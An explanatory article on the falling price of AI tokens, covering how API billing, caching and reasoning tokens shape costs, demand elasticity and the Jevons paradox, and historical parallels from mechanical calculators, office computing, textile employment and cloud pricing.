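# The falling price of AI tokens and what it does to AI adoption, jobs and profits

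## How AI is priced and why a price cut matters

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, read and write text in small fragments called tokens, and the companies that run the models charge by the token. Since commercial sales began, the price of a given level of performance has fallen many-fold each year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. The lowest price for a model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years.

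It is less obvious how buyers will respond to such a fall in price. They may keep the saving, or they may build things that weren't worth building at the old price, including things that do work people used to do. Much depends on what got cheaper and how much of a product's cost it made up before the price fell.

### Tokens and the bill

The usual rule of thumb, that a token is about three quarters of an English word, is becoming outdated. According to *Claude API Pricing 2026*, a guide by the software firm MetaCTO, a million tokens hold about 750,000 words on the AI company Anthropic's older Claude models. They hold about 555,000 on Claude 4.7 and later, because the newer tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) splits text into smaller pieces. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper at about 125,000.

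Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Customers pay for input tokens, which make up the question, instructions and any documents they send, and for output tokens, which the model produces. Output tokens cost more because the model generates them one at a time but processes a prompt in a single pass. Many models also produce reasoning tokens, the often lengthy working that comes before the answer. Customers pay the output rate for this working but rarely see it in full. Cached tokens are input that the model has already processed and can reuse, and sellers charge a small fraction of the normal input price for them.

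The bill is each quantity multiplied by its rate, added up. On 13 November 2026 Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and 20 cents per million for cached input. Its own worked example is an hour of coding:

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 10,000 | $4.00 | $0.040 |
| Cached input | 40,000 | $0.20 | $0.008 |
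| Output, including reasoning | 15,000 | $20.00 | $0.300 |
| Total | 65,000 | | $0.348 |

Without the cache, the same tokens would cost 50 cents. The example leaves out the fee for first storing text in the cache, which is at least 1.25 times the input price, and Anthropic also charges 8 cents an hour if it hosts the session. Output makes up less than a quarter of the tokens in the example but 86% of the cost. Reasoning often makes up most of the output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median 94.7% of the cost across benchmark runs with reasoning switched on.

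Agents use a higher share of input tokens than chats do. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, such as searching files or running programs, and it rereads its own history at each step. Suppose it takes 20 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens to the history. The final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has read 1,050,000 tokens in total. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, summarises research in which agents doing coding tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and input drove the high cost. Caching keeps this affordable. In the coding runs of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input was 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost, while output was under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. These figures are for the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its low-effort setting, at list prices.

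Most chatbot users pay a monthly subscription with a usage limit, or nothing. Per-token billing is mainly for developers, who connect their own software to a model. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes developers as paying one flat price per token with no volume discounts. This simplifies slightly, since Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait and says that heavy users may get discounts.

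### Four different prices

"The price of AI" can mean any of four things, and they can move in opposite directions.

A model's list price is its published price per million tokens. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* page listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, a hundredth of the price. An open-weight model may have a dozen list prices at once, because its parameters are public and any company can host and sell it.

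The effective price is the average price buyers paid per million tokens, after discounts, caching and switches between models. For the coding bill above, it is $5.35 ($0.348 for 65,000 tokens), or $7.69 without caching. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly flat through 2025, at around $1 for input and $2 to $4 for output, although they could not see caching discounts.

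The steep price declines are in the fixed-performance price, which is the lowest price at which any model on sale reaches a given benchmark score. But buyers kept moving to better models, which cost about as much as the previous generation had.

The last measure is the cost per task, which is the total price of all the tokens used to finish a piece of work. This is the figure a business should care about, and the list price is a poor guide to it. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more overall. On one competition maths problem that both models answered correctly, GPT-5.2 used fewer than 600 reasoning tokens and Gemini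 3 Flash used more than 11,000. When the researchers set the cost of reasoning tokens to zero, 70% of the reversals disappeared. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that a later version of the study found reversals in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons.

Moon also counts the money spent on wrong answers. On 30 competition problems in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 got all of them right at about 22 cents each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got 28 right at 2.5 cents per correct answer. Whether two more correct answers justify nearly nine times the cost per correct answer depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the buyer.

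The cost per task can rise even when the list price stays the same. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 at the same $5 and $25 as its predecessor, but with a new tokenizer that turned the same text into as much as 1.35 times as many tokens. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* measured 32 to 34% more tokens on long prompts. Anthropic responded that the new model needed fewer tokens overall on the company's internal coding test. That may well be true of coding, but it doesn't help a customer who mainly feeds in long documents.

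In this invented example, all four prices change. A law firm uses a seller's flagship model to summarise contracts. In the first year it sends each contract once, using 6,000 tokens at $10 per million. In the second year the seller's new flagship costs $5 per million tokens, or 50 cents for cached tokens, and a small model that performs as well as the old flagship also costs 50 cents. The firm runs the new flagship as an agent that checks each contract against earlier deals. This takes 300,000 tokens per contract, 240,000 of them cached.

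| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| List price of the flagship, per million tokens | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Effective price, per million tokens | $10.00 | $1.40 |
| Fixed-performance price, per million tokens | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| Cost per task | $0.06 | $0.42 |

Every price per token has fallen, but each contract now costs the firm seven times as much to process. The firm is not necessarily worse off, because it could have kept using the small model to produce the old kind of summary for a third of a cent each, and it preferred to buy something better.

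### What buyers do after a price cut

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price, other things equal. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) gives this standard definition, which holds only for very small price changes, and AI price cuts are much larger. At an elasticity of one, a 50% cut raises purchases by 100% rather than by 50%. Halving a price takes about 69 successive cuts of 1%, and each cut adds about 1% to a quantity that the earlier cuts have already raised.

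In general, if the elasticity stays constant at *e*, halving the price multiplies the tokens bought by 2 to the power *e*, and spending by half of that. Take a company that buys 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million and so spends $1,000. The price drops to $5:

| Elasticity | Tokens bought after the cut | Money spent after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 million | $707 |
| 1 | 200 million | $1,000 |
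| 2 | 400 million | $2,000 |

When the price elasticity of demand is below one, a price cut reduces total spending. At exactly one, spending does not change, and above one it rises. Estimates for comparable markets fall on both sides of one. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), for example, cites figures of about 0.5 to 1.2 for rented cloud computers.

"Other things equal" is the hard part of the definition. If a company buys twice as many tokens in the month after a price cut, the reason may be the cut or a better model that came out the same week. Elasticity also depends on whose price fell. When one host of an open-weight model lowers its price, it takes customers from other hosts of the same model, so its own elasticity will be higher than that of the whole market.

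### What the Jevons paradox requires

In the nineteenth century, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because steam power became cheaper and its use grew by more than enough to cancel the coal saved on each job. *Position* (2026), a paper about taxing tokens, recounts this argument and its common application to AI, which is that people will use AI more as it becomes cheaper.

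The Jevons paradox is the claim that using a resource more efficiently raises total use of that resource. For AI the resource is compute, meaning chip time and the electricity to run the chips. If a new technique halves the compute needed per token, and the price halves with it, total compute rises only if buyers take more than twice as many tokens, which requires an elasticity above one. Token use rises in every row of the table above, but that alone isn't a paradox, because people buy more of almost anything that gets cheaper.

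Demirer and colleagues state this condition exactly in their theory section, but their introduction describes the paradox more loosely, as falling prices raising the total quantity demanded. The looser version is common. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) says the paradox "applies directly to the token economy" and cites the surge in demand after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025. But token use can surge after a price cut whether the elasticity of demand is above or below one.

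People often use spending as a stand-in for compute because it is easier to observe, but this works only while prices and costs move together, which they don't always do. In *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, VeitB (2026) quotes the company's announcement of an 80% price cut for its GPT-5.6 Luna model. OpenAI credited engineering work that had lowered serving costs by 20% and made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Suppose the two together took 30% off the compute per token, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Buyers then take 2.24 times as many tokens, so their spending falls by 55% while total compute rises by 57%. The efficiency gain alone would not have raised compute. The rest of the price cut came out of the seller's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

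### When a product pays

Elasticity describes a crowd of buyers. For a single product the question is whether the price cut carries it past break-even. Using AI for a task pays when

value of the task > tokens + checking + corrections + integration

Checking is the time people spend reviewing the result. Corrections are the cost of an error multiplied by how often errors occur. Integration is the cost of connecting the model to the company's systems, spread over all the tasks it will do. *The Headless Firm* (2026) similarly divides the cost of agents into compute and the expected cost of errors, and notes that the loss from an error grows with the size of the transaction, however cheap compute becomes.

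Suppose an insurer pays clerks $3 to process a claim, and a model could do it with 200,000 tokens. Checking the model's work costs 80 cents per claim. One claim in 20 goes wrong and costs $10 to fix, which averages 50 cents per claim. Integration costs $20,000 over 100,000 claims, or 20 cents each. So everything except tokens comes to $1.50 per claim.

| Price per million tokens | Tokens per claim | Total cost per claim | Gain or loss against $3 |
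|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $4.00 | $5.50 | −$2.50 |
| $10.00 | $2.00 | $3.50 | −$0.50 |
| $5.00 | $1.00 | $2.50 | +$0.50 |
| $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.60 | +$1.40 |
| $0.05 | $0.01 | $1.51 | +$1.49 |

The product breaks even at $7.50 per million tokens and saves money below that price. The cut from $20 to $10 has no effect, because the insurer keeps using its clerks. The next cut, from $10 to $5, makes the product worth using. Once the price reaches 50 cents, further cuts save little. A 90% cut to 5 cents saves 9 cents a claim, and free tokens would save 10 cents, whereas halving the time spent on checking would save 40.

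At 50 cents per million tokens, the insurer also pays 10 cents for tokens it would have paid up to $1.50 for. The $1.40 difference is its consumer surplus, which revenue figures don't include.

A cut in token prices lowers the total cost of a task only in proportion to tokens' share of that cost. In the 50-cent row that share is 6%, so even if the insurer's use of AI had an elasticity of two with respect to total cost, its elasticity with respect to the token price would be only about 0.13. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) gives the same caution about companies that use models to evaluate work. If integration and review cost much more than inference, cheaper inference may not lead these companies to use much more of it.

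These calculations assume that each claim keeps using 200,000 tokens. The insurer could spend its saving on a stronger model, or on a second model that checks the first, and this would be worth the money if it cut the time clerks spend checking. Token demand would then keep growing long after tokens had become a trivial part of the original bill, as it did at the hypothetical law firm.

Tokens are a large expense for some users. Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* describes a team whose agents cost $10,000 a week, which Pike reckons is enough to hire a pretty good engineer. A 50% price cut would have saved that team $5,000 a week. Within a couple of days, the team had changed how it used the agents, and it greatly reduced the bill without a price cut while keeping most of its speed.

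## Cheaper calculation from clerks to personal computers

Before calculating machines, an employer who wanted more arithmetic done had to hire more clerks. Over the twentieth century, the cost of arithmetic fell further than that of any other good or service on record. Economists have measured this fall, studied its effects on offices and factories, and estimated that the makers of the machines kept little of the benefit.

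### One scale for clerks and computers

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computer power is the speed of a person who, working by hand, can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

Comparing machines with clerks is difficult because machines came to do things no clerk could. Until the Second World War almost every commercial machine only added, so Nordhaus used addition speed. For computers from the war to about 1975 he used a formula that also counts memory and the time taken to read data in and out. For later ones he used benchmark tests, whose tasks include playing chess and modelling the spread of pollutants. He then linked these measures into one scale. Small errors at the links could add up to a large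 one over a trillion-fold change, so he checked the scale by having an ordinary Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It did this arithmetic 470 billion times faster than hand calculation, compared with 410 billion times on the linked scale.

Nordhaus assumed that owning a machine costs 20% of its price each year, half in interest and half in lost value, and that the owner uses it for 2,000 hours a year. On that basis, an $809 Dell from late 2005 cost about 8 cents an hour before running costs. Dividing the cost of calculation by wages gives how long someone would have to work to pay for it. The table shows this working time for a million units of calculation, where one unit is what a person does by hand in a second. It uses the median device of each period and leaves out the 1980s.

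| Period | Working time that paid for a million units |
|---|---|
| By hand | 278 hours |
| Late 19th century | 53 hours |
| 1900–1939 | 31 hours |
| 1940s | 3.2 hours |
| 1950s | 4.3 minutes |
| 1960s | 10 seconds |
| 1970s | 0.14 seconds |
| 1990s | 5 millionths of a second |
| 2000–2006 | 30 billionths of a second |

From hand calculation to 2006, the cost of calculation relative to wages fell 73 trillion-fold, almost all of it after the mid-1940s. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were only about ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though it can't distinguish that year from nearby ones. For the next six decades, the cost relative to wages halved about every 18 months. In electricity's first half-century, its cost took nearly 12 years to halve. The lowest price of a GPT-4-class model fell 1,000-fold,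 halving about every ten weeks, but that figure covers only two years.

The early figures are rough, and estimates for the same pre-war machine can differ by a factor of three. The scale also measures something narrower than what people buy. It leaves out software and networks, and the processor in that $809 Dell sold for only $218. The rest of the price covered the disk drive, case, assembly and other items, which got cheaper more slowly. This is partly why official US price indexes for computers fell by roughly 20% a year between 1969 and 2004 while Nordhaus's measure fell by about 50%. (Both are logarithmic rates, so 50% here means a price about 39% lower after a year.) Coyle and Hampton (2023) later used Nordhaus's data in a study of computing prices that includes AI and rented cloud computing.

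### What each fall made affordable

The first calculator to sell in any number was the arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar patented in 1820. It was as big as an upright piano, and its buyers were mostly insurance companies and scientists. Nordhaus once tried a version of it and gave up after an hour without completing a single addition. By 1880, makers worldwide had produced only about 700 calculating machines of all kinds. Keyboard machines arrived in the mid-1880s, and production reached 120,000 in the first decade of the twentieth century and 780,000 in the second.

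A trial that the Burroughs company published in 1909 shows why offices wanted adding machines. A clerk on $8 a week took nine minutes to list and add a long column by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. If the clerk worked 48 hours a week, the machine saved about 2 cents a column. At an invented price of $300, an office with 48 columns a day, a full day's work for one clerk, would earn back the price in 300 working days. An office with five columns a day would take almost ten years. So offices with big ledgers bought machines first. Speed alone didn't determine whether offices switched to machines, either. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

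Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator was first used on a large scale in the US census of 1890. It could only count how many cards fell into each category. In a government test in 1889, it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds, much faster than any other method.

Electronic computers reached company offices in the 1950s. General Electric ran the payroll of its appliance plant in Louisville, Kentucky, on a UNIVAC computer in 1954. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) say that company-wide systems for jobs such as corporate accounting and stock control were already worth buying at the prices of the 1950s and 1960s, and were still the most valuable commercial use of computing in the 1990s. This is what one would expect if buyers start with the uses that are worth most to them. The price of computing relative to wages has fallen about 300-million-fold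 since the 1960s, and much of the added computing has gone to a great many smaller uses. Price wasn't the only constraint, because companies needed decades of work to get the best out of these systems.

The spreadsheet is the clearest case of a smaller use. VisiCalc, the first one for personal computers, came out in 1979 for the Apple II. A yearly budget with 50 lines and 12 months has about 600 sums, so at Nordhaus's seven seconds a sum, a person would need 70 minutes to redo it after changing one assumption. Few managers would have paid a clerk to do that 20 times in an afternoon to test different assumptions, but once recalculation was free, they did it all the time.

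As calculation got cheaper, people bought so much more of it that their total spending on it rose. Nordhaus estimates that the United States had about one unit of computer power per hour worked in the middle of the twentieth century and about a trillion units in 2005. Over the same period, the price relative to wages fell about 9-billion-fold measured from the median machine of the 1950s, or about 400-billion-fold measured from that of the 1940s. Either way, the quantity rose by more than the price fell, which implies a price elasticity of demand somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2. This estimate is crude, because computers also improved in ways this measure of computer power doesn't capture and some of the growth would have happened anyway. But it is consistent with Nordhaus's figures for computers, software and office equipment, which rose from 0.1% of the country's capital in 1945 to 2.3% in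 2000.

That small share also explains why the first decades of very fast price falls did little for the economy as a whole. Nordhaus says the benefit from one kind of equipment getting cheaper is roughly proportional to its share of all capital.

### Clerks, bookkeepers and routine work

During the Second World War the US Army employed people called computers, most of them women, to calculate the firing tables that gunners used to aim artillery. The Army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1946, largely to speed up this work. The occupation disappeared, but some of the people in it moved into the new job of programming, including six women who became ENIAC's first programmers.

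The number of bookkeepers and other clerks rose quickly as office machines spread over the nineteenth century. Machines began to take over the calculating part of the job only with electronic computers. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) describes this as a reversal and identifies the falling price of computing as the underlying cause.

They divide work into tasks, and call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, as with adding up a ledger. Driving through city traffic wasn't routine in 2003, because nobody could write the rules down. As computing gets cheaper, employers use it in place of people for routine tasks. It also makes people more productive at the remaining tasks, for instance by letting a lawyer search past cases more thoroughly. Demand therefore moves towards people who are good at solving problems and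 dealing with other people, who in the data tend to be graduates.

In the mathematical version, a computer is a perfect substitute for a person doing routine work. No employer will pay a person more for that work than a computer would cost, so the routine wage falls in step with the price of computing. Suppose routine and non-routine work count equally in production, and the price of computing halves. The routine wage also halves, and employers use four times as much routine work for each unit of non-routine work, which doubles the non-routine wage. Computers do all the extra routine work, and fewer people do routine work because those who could do either kind switch to non-routine work, which now pays better.

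To test this, Autor and colleagues measured what people did at work by matching the US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations, to census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. They scored each task on a scale where the average for 1960 is 50. Between 1970 and 1998, routine mental work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3, while work involving managing and communicating rose by 11.5 points and analytical work by 6.8. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before most industries had computers.

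The shifts were concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Industries that relied heavily on routine work in 1960 tended to adopt computers more. The model predicts that an industry with a routine share ten percentage points higher than another's would have about 13 percentage points more of its workers using a computer by 1997. The routine share explains only about a tenth of the variation in computer adoption among 140 industries.

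The work within some jobs also changed while their titles stayed the same. A government careers handbook from 1976 described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers. By 2000 the same handbook described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Autor and colleagues estimate that, taken together, these changes in tasks can explain 60% of the growth in demand for college-educated workers, relative to others, between 1970 and 1998.

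The weak point is the link between falling prices and changes in jobs. Every industry faced the same falling price, so the data can't show what would have happened without it. Autor and colleagues say the ideal experiment would compare two identical economies, only one of which got cheaper computers. Instead, they show that the industries with the most routine work to replace bought more computers and then changed more. The 60% figure also depends on how they measured tasks. When they used broader measures, the link between computers and the decline of routine mental work was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

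Their examples of what computers couldn't do are also out of date. In 2003 these included reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque and making a persuasive argument, and language models now do both. The mechanism doesn't depend on which tasks computers can do, but office workers could take comfort from it only while tasks like these were beyond computers.

### Why cheaper cloth first needed more weavers

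A machine that takes over part of a job doesn't always reduce the number of people doing it, because lower prices may greatly increase the industry's sales. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) follows American cotton textiles, steel and cars over two centuries. For a century or more, jobs in these industries grew along with output per worker, but they later declined as output per worker kept rising. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In primary steel, the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

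Bessen's explanation is that demand for cloth became less elastic. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the uses that matter most to them, so a price cut adds many new uses. Once people have all the shirts and curtains they want, another cut adds very few.

In a hypothetical town, a yard of cloth takes eight hours to make at first, and each new generation of looms halves that time. Labour is the only cost, wages are $1 an hour, and everyone works 40 hours a week.

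| Hours per yard | Price per yard | Yards sold a week | Workers needed | Elasticity over the latest price cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $8.00 | 100 | 20 | |
| 4 | $4.00 | 300 | 30 | 1.6 |
| 2 | $2.00 | 800 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 1 | $1.00 | 1,400 | 35 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | $0.50 | 1,760 | 22 | 0.3 |

The looms improve at the same rate throughout. Employment doubles while the elasticity is above one, then falls almost to its starting level once the elasticity drops below one.

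The town example favours the weavers because it assumes that every hour saved lowers the price of cloth. If labour were only half the cost of cloth, halving the labour would cut the price by a quarter. Sales would still have to double to keep everyone employed, which would require a price elasticity of demand of about 2.4. If the mill owner kept the saving as profit, the price wouldn't fall and half the weavers would lose their jobs immediately.

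Imports account for some of the later losses, especially since the mid-1990s, though Bessen thinks technology and changing demand caused most of them. In *Automation and jobs*, a short summary of the work, he calls fears of large job losses from automation misplaced, since history shows that it often raises employment in the industries it reaches. But he expects some industries to shrink today while others grow, and thinks workers may face disruptive moves between them.

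The optimistic half of this depends on each unit of output still needing some human work. In the cloth example, every yard still needs a person, just for less time. That was also true of the adding machine. A clerk who had one needed a sixth of the time for each column, so offices would need more clerk-hours if they wanted more than six times as many columns. A computer adds the column without a clerk, so however many more sums the firm wants, it won't hire anyone to do them. This may be why the number of clerks grew in the age of office machines and why they lost ground to computers, although bookkeepers did a good deal besides adding up. For AI, then, it matters how much human work, if any, a cheaper model leaves in each unit of output.

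### Who kept the savings

Banks and insurers were heavy users of early mainframes, the large central computers that companies bought before personal computers. Their gains are hard to measure directly because nobody has a good count of what a bank produces. Bresnahan (1986), in *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance*, instead inferred the gains from how much computing they bought. A bank that pays $50 for another hour of computing must expect at least $50 of benefit from it, so the amounts bought as the price falls show how much each additional hour is worth to the buyers.

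Suppose a bank would buy 10 hours of computer time a month at $100 an hour, 30 at $50 and 100 at $20, with purchases rising steadily between these points. When the price drops from $100 to $20, the bank saves $80 on each of the 10 hours it was already buying. On each of the 90 additional hours, it gains the difference between what the hour is worth to it and $20. The bank gains $2,950 a month in total and pays the computer maker $2,000. The $2,950 is consumer surplus, like the insurer's $1.40 a claim, but added up along the whole demand curve.

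Bresnahan found a very large gain that the computer manufacturers did not capture. Wildman (1992), in *Information Technology, Productivity, and Trade Implications*, reports his figure as five times what the financial firms spent. Wildman admired the method but showed how much it assumes. The financial firms have to compete hard enough to pass the benefit on to their customers. One firm's computing must not help its rivals, and if it does, the estimate is too low. The method also fits badly when a bank pays once for a database that serves all its customers, because the bank usually couldn't recover that fixed cost under the competition the method assumes. And if banks bought more computing partly because software had improved, the method counts the value of the better software as a gain from cheaper hardware.

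Later estimates point the same way but are smaller. Brynjolfsson (1994), in *Some Estimates of the Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, used four methods on US data for 1987 and put the value to consumers at about three times what equipment makers were paid. *How Much Better is Bigger, Faster & Cheaper?*, a study of 1980s mainframes, found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 25 to 30% a year, while a cost-of-living index based on what buyers valued fell by only 10 to 15%. Buyers valued the extra power, but a machine twice as powerful was worth less than twice as much to them.

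A computer maker's revenue has to cover the cost of building the machines, so its profit is smaller. In a 2004 paper, summarised in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming had kept about 2.2% of the value created by innovation as extra profit since the Second World War. They keep around 7% at first, and that share then shrinks.

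A simple example shows how the inventor's 7% share can shrink so far. Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society. The inventor keeps $7 in the first year, and imitators then take away a fifth of the remaining profit each year. Over ten years the inventor collects about $31 out of $1,000, or 3.1%. Over twenty years the inventor collects about $35 out of $2,000, or 1.7%, because the public still gains $100 a year while the inventor's profit keeps shrinking.

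The 2.2% is an average over thousands of firms and half a century, so it is a poor guide to how much a single company with a strong patent or customers who can't easily leave would keep. It also depends on productivity statistics, which measure services like banking poorly. Still, only a very unusual firm would keep most of the value it creates.

Nordhaus used the estimate to examine the technology shares of the late 1990s. If productivity growth in the "new economy" had jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995, and its firms could keep 90% of the resulting gains, their market value should have risen by about $6 trillion, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If the firms could keep only 2.2% of the gains, the same productivity boom would have justified a proportionally smaller rise of about $150 billion.

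## Cloud computing and the cost of starting a company

By the early 2000s computing power was cheap, but a company starting an online service still had to buy servers before it had any customers, and enough of them to handle its busiest day. In March 2006 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the online retailer's computing arm, began renting out storage at 15 cents per gigabyte per month. In August it added virtual machines, which are shares of a physical server that behave like separate computers, from 10 cents an hour. Customers paid for what they used and could stop at any time, so a new company no longer had to buy servers in advance.

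Companies had sold time on shared mainframes since the 1950s. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) recounts that this business collapsed after the personal computer arrived. With cloud computing, a small customer could now rent a great many machines at short notice. In 2008 Animoto, a start-up that made videos out of people's photos, offered its service through Facebook. *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox, Griffith and colleagues, 2009) reports that Animoto went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days, and that demand later fell well below the peak. At 10 cents an hour, 3,500 machines cost $8,400 a day. Buying them at an assumed $2,000 each would have cost $7 million, and most would soon have stood idle.

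Metering also makes mistakes more expensive, as the Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing Co Invention for the Masses* (2020) points out. A faulty program that keeps starting new machines runs up a bill, whereas on a company's own server it would only use up spare capacity. The paper also says that the cloud created a new type of worker with cloud skills, so renting didn't remove all the work of running computers.

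### How far prices fell

Byrne and colleagues used archived web pages to collect the prices AWS posted between 2009 and 2016. AWS offered 55 kinds of virtual machine in that period and kept replacing them with better ones, so a simple average of posted prices would mean little. For each pair of neighbouring quarters, the researchers estimated how a machine's price depended on its processor power, memory, disk space, operating system and location. They took the price change to be whatever difference between the two quarters these features couldn't explain. Storage needed no such adjustment, because a terabyte holds the same amount of data in any year.

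Their indexes imply these falls:

| Service | Start of data to end of 2013 | End of 2013 to end of 2016 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (from early 2009) | 22% | 37% | 51% |
| Databases (from mid-2010) | 13% | 56% | 62% |
| Storage, first terabyte (from early 2009) | 43% | 73% | 85% |

Byrne and colleagues report that cloud prices fell by an average of about 7% a year for computing, 12% for databases and 17% for storage. Compounding the changes in their computing index gives a fall nearer 9% a year.

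AWS prices didn't change in most quarters. The biggest cuts came in the first half of 2014, when the price of computing fell by 28%, databases by 41% and storage by 65% within a single quarter. Microsoft had begun posting its cloud prices early that year, and Google did so later. Byrne and colleagues suspect that AWS was partly responding to this competition. The timing fits, but this is hard to prove with one seller's prices.

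These are list prices for machines rented by the hour with no commitment. AWS gave discounts to heavy users and to customers who paid in advance, so a company moving to those terms would have seen its costs fall faster for a while. The researchers had no sales figures, so a rarely used machine counts as much as a popular one in the computing and database indexes.

Coyle and Nguyen (2018), in *Cloud Computing and National Accounting*, used a simpler method for the United Kingdom, dividing Amazon's prices by the company's own measure of processor power. They also found that prices fell sharply, both before and after adjusting for quality. Coyle and Hampton extended the series to the end of 2022. Prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new rivals entered the British market, and have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

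Coyle and Hampton also estimated the cost of computation on the processors themselves. After inflation, it fell by about 19% a year between 2005 and 2015, roughly twice as fast as AWS's computing prices, but by only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. The electricity, buildings and staff behind a rented machine don't get cheaper as fast as chips do. The slower fall in chip costs probably also explains some of the slower fall in cloud prices.

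### Why official statistics missed much of it

Statistical agencies usually measure inflation by following the price of the same product over time. Suppose a cloud company rents out a machine for 10 cents an hour and then adds one that is twice as powerful at the same price. An index that follows the old machine's price records no change, but a customer who switches now pays half as much for the same computing.

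In early 2014, AWS introduced machines that cost about as much per hour as the old ones but were much better, so most of the 28% fall in price did not show up in the posted prices. When one cloud product replaced another, the US producer price index assumed that the price had changed by the average for similar products, which left out the improvement in the processor. Coyle and Nguyen (2020), in *Cloud Computing, Cross-Border Data Flows and New Challenges for Measurement in Economics*, say that the price indexes used in official statistics did not capture the rapid fall in cloud prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows that the same problem has returned with AI models.

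When a price index understates a fall in prices, statisticians who use it also understate how much people bought. If spending on cloud services doubles while the true price halves, customers are getting four times as much computing, but statisticians whose index shows no price change will report only twice as much.

Large cloud companies assembled many of their own servers from parts, and Byrne and colleagues think the official count of equipment investment mostly left these out. They roughly estimate that $58 billion was missing for 2015. This would help explain why official figures showed weak investment in computers while cloud companies were rapidly building data centres.

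### More attempts, smaller cheques

In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) studied how cheap rented servers affected the funding of new companies. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and expect to make most of their money from a few of them. The researchers compared start-ups in industries where AWS made launching a company much cheaper, such as online services, with start-ups in other industries, before and after 2006. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all start-ups equally, such as a general shortage of money.

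In the industries that benefited from the cloud, the first investment in a company shrank by about a fifth relative to other industries. Venture firms nearly doubled the number of first investments they made there each year, but later investments in those companies did not rise to match. The firms took board seats less often and were more likely to abandon a company after the first round. Venture investors call this approach "spray and pray".

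The reasoning behind the pattern is that a first investment buys information. The investor pays for a test of the idea and puts in more money only if the test goes well. A test is worth paying for when

chance of success × gain if it succeeds > cost of the test

Suppose an investor would gain $10 million from each idea that works, after paying to expand it. Ten ideas have a 20% chance of working, and 40 have a 5% chance. Before the cost of testing, the expected gain is $2 million for each of the stronger ideas and $500,000 for each of the weaker ones. If a test costs $1 million, only the ten stronger ideas are worth testing. If renting servers cuts the cost of a test to $200,000, all 50 are worth testing.

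| | Test costs $1 million | Test costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | 10 | 50 |
| Expected successes | 2 | 4 |
| Expected failures | 8 | 46 |
| Spent on tests | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected gain after paying for tests | $10 million | $30 million |

The success rate drops from 20% to 8%, but the investor makes three times as much. A rising failure rate is therefore what one would expect when investors can afford to try less likely ideas, some of which turn out to be good, and is not a sign that they have become careless. The price elasticity of demand for tests is exactly one in this example, and it would be higher if there were more weak ideas to test.

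This depends on the test being informative. A few months of running a website can show whether people want it. A company developing a drug can rent servers as cheaply as anyone, but it still has to pay for laboratory work and clinical trials before it knows much. Ewens and colleagues found that the change in funding favoured businesses whose prospects could be tested quickly and cheaply, and that the relative share of complex technologies fell.

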